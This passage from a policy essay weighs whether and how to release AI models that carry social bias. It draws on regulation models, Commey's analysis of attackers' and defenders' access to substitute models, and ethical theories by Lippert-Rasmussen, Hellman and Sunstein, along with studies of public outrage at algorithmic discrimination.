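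In the model, developers are also more optimistic than the rest of society about harm to other people, and a regulator cannot observe their true beliefs. Liability fails for these reasons. Suppose a release would earn a developer $10 million but might cause $100 million of harm, and the law would make the developer pay for all of it. The regulator thinks the probability of harm is 20% and expects a loss of $20 million. The developer thinks it is 5%, expects to pay $5 million and goes ahead. If they agreed on the probability, liability alone would lead the developer to the right decision.

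A tax on expected harm has a related problem. To correct for a developer's optimism, the regulator would have to know how optimistic the developer is, and developers would pretend to be more worried than they are to pay less tax. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should allow immediate release when it is fairly certain the harm is small, and otherwise require a limited test, then approve or forbid full release based on the result.

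Much of this applies to social bias. The people harmed are often not the customers, and a developer that has worked on an AI model for a year may well rate it more highly than its critics do. Liability is even weaker for bias than the theoretical model assumes, because it covers only harm that someone can detect and trace. If courts identify only one in 20 wrongful rejections, even a developer with accurate beliefs will expect to pay for only a twentieth of the damage.

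The model's account of testing is less realistic because it assumes users are interchangeable. A test with 10,000 people who all write standard English would reveal nothing about how a system treats people who don't. A test for bias has to include the groups the system might harm, in the uses where harm is likely. A regulator would also find it much easier to approve a résumé screener after a trial with 50 employers than to approve a general-purpose model for every use at once.

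Guerreiro and colleagues measure social welfare by the regulator's beliefs, which assumes that the cautious regulator judges the risk correctly and the optimistic developer does not. But a regulator that exaggerated the danger would hold back useful models, and only the test results would correct the error. People who regard official definitions of bias as one-sided would reject the assumption, although they might accept a test with a threshold known in advance.

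In the model, the test has no value if nobody can reverse the first release, so the regulator should allow or forbid the system at the start. A developer of an open-weight system can avoid this problem by hosting it during the test and publishing the weights afterwards. Commey records that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, offered its Kimi K3 model as a hosted service in July 2026 and released the weights 11 days later. That is long enough for a set of matched-pair tests, but hardly for a trial with employers.

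### Who has to wait

In the models discussed so far, a delay affects everyone equally. Commey starts from the fact that some people can get a similar model elsewhere. He writes about misuse by attackers, such as criminals who want to use a model to break into computers. A well-funded attacker may steal the model's weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign equivalent. Volunteers who maintain small pieces of software often have none of these options, so withholding a model can delay defenders more than attackers.

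In his main example, attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute and defenders about 1.43 years. If the chance of finding one stays constant over time, the share of a group that has one after *t* years is

1 − e^(−λt)

where λ is 1 divided by the group's average time. After a year, about 61% of attackers have a substitute, compared with 50% of defenders. Immediate release would therefore have given a new capability to 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders.

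But release is not always better. Easy access also helps casual criminals, who would rarely find a substitute, and nobody can recall open weights. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing open weights with built-in safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for selected defenders followed by public release in 31.3%, and continued control by the developer in 18.3%. Open weights with few safeguards were best in the rest. These shares depend heavily on the ranges he chose for the inputs, which he did not estimate from data. Continued control was best in 32.3% of cases when he widened the ranges and in 7.7% when he narrowed them.

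His question about who is delayed also applies to bias. Large employers can quickly switch to a rival's screening tool, so one developer's delay may not help their applicants. A clinic that relies on the developer's model for a language no rival handles well has no substitute and feels the full effect of the delay. Before withholding a model, a developer should therefore find out what its likely users would do instead and how biased the alternatives are.

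The idea of early access for defenders also applies to auditors, who can use the time before public release to look for bias. That time helps only if the developer also finishes a remedy. By the same formula, a remedy that takes a year on average has a 39% chance of being ready within six months. To have the 70% chance required in the worked example, the remedy would have to take under five months on average.

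The attackers in Commey's analysis want to do harm, whereas an employer with a biased hiring model usually wants good employees and may not know about the bias. Withholding the model from that employer prevents both the harm and the benefit, and there is no separate hostile group to withhold it from instead. Built-in corrections should also work better against bias than against attacks. A skilled attacker will remove a safeguard from open weights, but an ordinary employer has no reason to remove a correction that makes its hiring fairer, and some reason to keep it, because applicants can sue the employer. Commey's analysis does apply almost unchanged to a propagandist who wants prejudiced text and will look for a model that supplies it. Delaying a model does little to stop that user once a comparable open-weight model is available.

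## How to weigh benefit to many against harm to some

People who agreed on every fact about a biased model could still disagree about releasing it. The people who gain from a model are often not the people it harms, and an insult or a lost career may be a kind of loss that saving other people time can't make up for. Suppose a model would raise the well-being of 900,000 people by 10 units each and, through its bias, lower that of another 100,000 people by 20 units each, where a unit can be any amount that is the same for everyone. Most of the 100,000 belong to one ethnic group.

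### Adding up gains and losses

Cost-benefit analysis, which governments often use to judge regulations, adds up everyone's gains and subtracts everyone's losses:

900,000 × 10 − 100,000 × 20 = 9,000,000 − 2,000,000 = 7,000,000

The total is positive, so someone who judges by the sum would release the model. This method is morally appealing because a unit of benefit counts the same whoever gains or loses it. It also requires people who favour delay to count those who would go without the model's help.

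But no one receives the total of 7 million, and the 100,000 are worse off. Economists' partial answer is that the gainers could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Full compensation would take 2 million units, or about 2.2 from each gainer, who would keep about 7.8. If the gainers did compensate the losers, few people would object to the distribution. However, the usual version of this test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, requires only that they could, so a model can pass even if its users give a rejected applicant nothing.

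Compensating people for social bias is also hard, because someone has to find the people it harmed. If courts identify one in 20 of them, 5,000 people get their 20 units back and the other 95,000 still have a combined loss of 1.9 million units. A tax on developers could pay for legal help or training for the whole group, but some of the money would go to people the model never harmed.

Money may be the wrong remedy. *What's so bad about discrimination?* argues that discrimination is bad because it undermines equality of opportunity, and considers the problem of "buying off" its victims. On that account, paying a woman whom biased software has shut out of engineering does not restore her opportunity to enter it.

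Another argument for adding up gains and losses is that people might consent to it if they had to choose before knowing which group they would be in. If each had a 90% chance of gaining 10 units and a 10% chance of losing 20, the expected gain would be 7, and they might well accept. The economist John Harsanyi used this kind of reasoning to defend maximising average well-being. It works well for a vaccine with a rare side effect that could strike anyone. Social bias is different because people usually know which group they are in. A Black applicant assessed by a model biased against Black applicants never had the 90% chance of gaining, and can lose again whenever another company adopts the model.

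Some philosophers, influenced by T. M. Scanlon, would compare complaints one person at a time. Each person harmed would lose 20 units if the developer released the model, while each person who would benefit would miss only 10 if it didn't, so those harmed have the stronger complaint. Applied strictly, this method would block the model even if 900 million people gained 10 units each, a result few people would accept.

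### Giving priority to people who are worse off

Someone can accept that the larger group gains 9 million units in total and the smaller group loses 2 million, and still reach the opposite verdict by counting each unit lost as more than 4.5 times as important as each unit gained.

Prioritarianism offers a reason for such a weight. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more morally the worse off its recipient is. In *Private Discrimination*, the philosopher Lippert-Rasmussen (2006) uses this view to explain why discrimination is usually wrong. He takes his version from Richard Arneson, who also gives more weight to gains that people deserve. Prioritarians do not value equality for its own sake, so they see no improvement in making a rich person poorer if nobody else benefits.

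Lippert-Rasmussen does not say how large the weights should be. One simple way to choose them is to measure moral value by the logarithm of well-being, so that halving a person's well-being is equally bad wherever she starts. The table assumes that all 900,000 people who gain rise from 100 to 110 in well-being.

| Smaller group's well-being, before and after | Weight of a unit lost, compared with a unit gained | Release the model? |
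|---|---|---|
| 100 → 80 | 1.2 | Yes |
| 40 → 20 | 3.6 | Yes |
| 30 → 10 | 5.8 | No |

A prioritarian gives extra weight to people who are badly off, but might still release a model that harms a disadvantaged minority. The case for release is stronger if the people who gain are poorer than those who lose, as they might be if most of the benefit went to patients at clinics in Nairobi.

Lippert-Rasmussen defines discrimination as treating someone disadvantageously because they belong to a "socially salient" group. A group is salient if belonging to it affects how people treat one another in many parts of life, so race and sex count but having green eyes doesn't. He thinks such treatment deserves its own name because the harm spreads and accumulates. When somebody treats one Black person as inferior, people may come to see other Black people that way too. And while one biased rejection may do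 an applicant almost no harm, the harm is likely to rise steeply once she has had many.

He therefore applies the priority view to whole sets of acts as well as to single ones. Suppose 20 companies' models each unfairly reject the same woman, and together keep her out of work for a year. Each developer could correctly report that removing its model would have changed little, so a regulator that assessed the models one by one would approve all 20.

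Lippert-Rasmussen's account also offers a way to judge recent hiring models that slightly favour women or Black applicants. He distinguishes discrimination that helps worse-off people from the more familiar kind that harms them. But prioritarian weights apply to individuals, so a preference for women is not acceptable just because women on average have had fewer opportunities. If the software rejects a poor man in favour of a rich woman, a prioritarian has reason to object.

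### Wrongs that cause no measurable loss

Other philosophers think that discrimination can wrong people who lose nothing. Hellman (2014), in *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect*, argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans someone. An action demeans a person if it expresses that she is less worthy of concern or respect and whoever does it has the power to put her down.

Hellman's main example is Rosa Parks, who refused to move to the back of a segregated bus in Montgomery, Alabama. Parks defied the rule and was not humiliated, but the city still demeaned her. What an action expresses depends on its context. A school that sends teenagers to the back of the bus does not insult them, partly because teenagers like sitting there and partly because there is no history of denying them rights. Power matters too, much as it does in giving orders, where an employee can tell her boss what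 to do but cannot order him to do it.

Suppose an employer's software gives Latoya Baker a lower score than Claire because of her name, but the employer cancels the vacancy. Latoya loses nothing and never hears about the score. On Hellman's account, the employer has still wronged Latoya if the scoring was demeaning. Reinhardt, in *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?*, applies this point to algorithms, holding that demeaning treatment is wrong whether or not the person perceives it. A harm-based account has more trouble with the case. *Harmless discrimination* (2015) objects that Lippert-Rasmussen's harm-based theory cannot recognise harmless discrimination as wrong. Lippert-Rasmussen could answer that the employer's practice still harms other applicants, but that explains only why they have a complaint, not why Latoya does.

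Lippert-Rasmussen describes a private charity that spends most of its money on middle-aged white Protestant men. It discriminates, but it harms nobody compared with giving nothing. Many AI models resemble that charity. A transcription model might give 900,000 people 10 units of benefit each and 100,000 speakers of African American Language only 2 each. Everyone gains, so both a person who adds up benefits and a prioritarian would release it if the only alternative were no model. On Hellman's account, whether the unequal service is wrong depends on what it expresses. The same poor service could demean people whose dialect others have long treated as a mark of ignorance, but not people with a cold.

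Yun, Wagner and Heilinger (2024), in *It is not About Bias but Discrimination*, extend Hellman's account to language models. They discuss GPT-3 stories that linked women with family, feelings and appearance, and men with politics, war and sport. In their view, the stories demeaned women by giving them a lower status, and the model had enough power to do this because it was widely used. They conclude that developers should reduce such bias whatever its effects.

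Yun and colleagues' argument is weaker for stories than for hiring. People can reasonably disagree about whether a story about a devoted mother expresses that women are worth less, and Hellman notes that people still disagree about whether single-sex schooling demeans girls. Yun and colleagues also establish the model's power largely by pointing to its effects on people's lives, so their argument relies on harm, which it was supposed to avoid. Hellman's examples of power are abilities such as firing or jailing someone. A chatbot that writes a story has no such ability, unlike an employer that uses a model to reject applicants.

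Hellman also doubts that the law should forbid every demeaning act by a private person or company, because privacy, liberty and the difficulty of administering such a law matter too. In the worked example, compensation of 2.2 units from each gainer would make up for the measurable loss but, on her account, would not cancel the wrong. Somebody would still have to decide whether preventing the wrong justified withholding 9 million units of benefit, and Hellman does not say how to weigh one against the other.

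### Precaution when both choices carry risk

Supporters of delay often rely on the precautionary principle when they do not know how large a harm will be. Suppose the 100,000 might lose either 20 units each or 200. At 200, the total loss is 20 million, far more than the benefit. Someone who multiplied each loss by its probability would release the model if the chance of the larger loss was below about 39%. A cautious regulator might refuse to release it even at 10%, or might say that nobody can estimate the chance and require the developer to rule out the larger loss first.

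The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because doing nothing also carries risks. If the model were withheld, 900,000 people would lose 10 units each, and the other 100,000 would be left to human decision-makers, who may treat them worse than the model would. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to provide clear guidance only because people notice some risks, often the new ones, and overlook the rest.

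One reply is that causing harm is worse than failing to help. A developer that releases the model makes 100,000 people worse off, while holding it back leaves everyone where they were. Many people accept this distinction, and it would justify giving the losses some extra weight. It is less persuasive for a hospital or government that already runs a biased system. A hospital is responsible for what its staff do to patients now, including any harm the existing bias causes while it waits for a perfect replacement.

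Sunstein accepts special precautions against catastrophes, particularly when nobody can assign probabilities to them. Most social bias does not fit that description, since researchers can often measure it. The case for such precautions is stronger when a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that people will use to allocate medical care, because patients may die and the developer cannot recall the copies.

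### Whether the model discriminates or the people behind it

These theories concern what agents do to one another, and it is unclear whether a model is the right kind of agent. A model can treat people differently because of their race, and Lippert-Rasmussen's definition does not require malice or even that the discriminator foresees the disadvantage. But he has in mind discriminators such as employers, sellers, clubs and other agents. An employer that ranks applicants by a model's scores fits this description, even if nobody at the company knows that names affect the scores.

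Yun and colleagues go further and treat the language model itself as the party with power. That seems mistaken for most decisions, because a model can't refuse anyone a job or loan until an organisation uses its scores to decide who gets one. Looking for the people responsible is also more practical, because they can explain a decision, pay for the damage and change what they do next time.

It can still be hard to say which people are responsible for a result, because developers, their customers and individual users all contribute to it. Klenk (2025) argues in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that generative AI redistributes responsibility among them and sometimes obscures it. He adds that people tend to experience a model's output as though a person had produced it, which may lead them to defer to its "judgments". For example, a recruiter who says "the AI preferred Claire" may partly believe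 that someone else made the decision.

A developer that found a racial gap and hid it is clearly to blame, as is an employer that ignored a warning. But bias can also occur when nobody behaves badly. For example, a developer may test its model carefully and an employer may follow the instructions, but a bias appears only when the employer adds a description of its company culture. Lippert-Rasmussen allows that an employer can be involved in indirect discrimination "perhaps blamelessly". The applicants have still lost their interviews, so a duty to correct the bias and reconsider them should not depend on proving that somebody was to blame.

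### Weaker outrage at algorithms

Public anger helps make companies correct discrimination, and it may be weaker when software discriminates. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues report eight studies of this in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. In one, 770 Americans read about a fictional technology company that hired almost no women because of how it screened applications. Some read that a human resources specialist had given women low ratings, and others read that an algorithm had. Average outrage was 73 out of 100 at the specialist's actions and 61 at the algorithm's.

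Participants were less outraged by the algorithm than by a human, mainly because they saw less prejudice behind the algorithm's ratings. When another group read that the algorithm came from a company known for treating women badly, they were as outraged as people who read about a human. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, the difference in outrage was larger for those who said they knew more about AI.

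In the last study, men considered a lawsuit in which rejected women accused a company of intentional discrimination. They rated the company's liability at 67 out of 100 when a person had screened the applications and 49 when an algorithm had. The lower rating may be reasonable, because a company can install a biased tool without meaning to exclude women, and Bigman and colleagues do not call the weaker reaction irrational. But the same leniency would be a mistake for a company that knew about the bias and kept using the tool, or for a claim that does not require intent.

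Blaming the algorithm may not protect the company's reputation either. In one study, participants disliked a company for using an algorithm to screen applicants even before they learned that it discriminated. Once they learned this, they were about as angry at that company as at one whose human specialist had discriminated. In another study, participants judged the company that used an algorithm slightly less harshly. All eight studies used short fictional cases, and most participants had no personal stake in them.

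Later research conflicts on the direction of the effect. Tao, Wan and Wen (2024) found that Chinese citizens assigned less blame for errors when AI had made or assisted the decision. But in four studies reported in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), people attributed more sexism to an algorithm than to a human who did the same thing. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) notes similar conflicts in research on self-driving cars, where people blamed the automated driver more than a human in some comparisons and less in others.

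The evidence about whom people blame is more useful for policy. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), concerns about fairness and harm made people blame an AI system's designers and users more, but hardly changed how much they blamed the system. When a person and an AI work as a team, people shift responsibility onto the person, according to *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026). A recruiter could therefore take most of the blame for a recommendation that she had four minutes to check. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands, who held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by an official. They assigned more responsibility when the public body had developed the algorithm itself, which gives a council that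 wants to avoid blame a reason to buy its software instead.

Accountability should not depend on public anger, since people may never hear about a small gap in interview rates and might not be very angry if they did. Mandatory audits work without that anger if a regulator enforces them, and so does a law that imposes liability for unjustified disparities without requiring proof of a prejudiced motive.

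### What the views recommend

Each of these ethical views supports different policies for different models. The table shows when each view gives the most reason to delay, restrict or monitor a model.

| View | Delay the model | Restrict a use | Release and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up gains and losses | When a remedy will save more than people lose by waiting | When that use does more harm than good | When corrections are worth more than the monitoring costs |
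| Priority to the worse off | When the people harmed are badly off and would gain little | Even at some cost to the total | When tests look first at the people with most to lose |
| Hellman's account | When demeaning treatment runs through most uses | When powerful organisations would use the model to treat people as inferior | When tests count unequal treatment that cost nobody anything |
| Narrow precaution | When harm may be severe and nobody could undo it | Until tests rule out severe harm | When the provider can withdraw the model |

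The views agree most often on restriction. Suppose all the harm in the example comes from screening job applicants, and screening provides 1 of each gainer's 10 units. Forbidding screening would leave 900,000 people with 9 units each and nobody harmed. The total would rise from 7 million to 8.1 million units, and the rule would also protect the worse-off group, prevent the demeaning treatment and satisfy a cautious regulator.

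The agreement ends when the harmful use is worth more to the gainers. If screening provided 3 of the 10 units, forbidding it would reduce the total to 6.3 million, and someone who only added up gains and losses would allow it. The dividing line is about 2.2 units per gainer, the same amount needed for compensation, because either way the gainers would give up 2 million units to spare the losers. A prioritarian would accept a larger sacrifice, and a follower of Hellman might do so even if the applicants' losses were small.

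All of them would also want a developer to fix a bias that it can remove easily without making the model worse for anyone. They disagree most about stories and ordinary conversation, where the harm is hard to measure and spread across many uses. Someone who judges by total effects would want evidence that the stories change how people behave before delaying a useful model. Yun and colleagues would want the stories corrected even without that evidence. Klenk wants developers to distinguish biases that perpetuate injustice from those that give writing its style or cultural character, which is sensible, but someone has to decide which biases belong in each group.

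### Who should decide

A developer is poorly placed to weigh these gains and losses alone, since it earns money from the people who benefit from the model and may never meet those it harms. A simple vote would not be much fairer. If everyone in the example voted for their own interests, the vote would favor the model nine to one, and the majority would not have to compensate the minority.

A veto for the smaller group would shift bargaining power to its members. They could demand anything from 20 units each, which would cover their losses, to 90, which would leave the gainers with nothing. They could also refuse every offer and deprive 900,000 people of the model. Someone would have to speak for the group, whose members may disagree, as the annotators who judged training text in African American Language did. Some members may also need the model more than anyone else does.

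Affected people can have influence without a veto. They often know which insults and disadvantages a test should look for, so a regulator could let their organisations choose some of the tests and see the full results. If the results were bad, those organisations could have the right to demand a review and get a written answer by a fixed date. Hellman's account gives affected people a further role, because it requires a judge to interpret what an action means, and a judge who has never faced a particular prejudice may need help to recognise it.

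Legislatures should set the final limits on models used in hiring, lending and medical care, because any threshold trades one group's losses against another's gains and voters can remove legislators who choose badly. Minorities still need courts and discrimination law, since legislators may care as little about them as the majority does. This arrangement also leaves out people in other countries. A model may count caste against a Dalit applicant in Chennai, who has no vote in Brussels or California. She depends on Indian law and on whether the developer consulted anyone like her before releasing the model.
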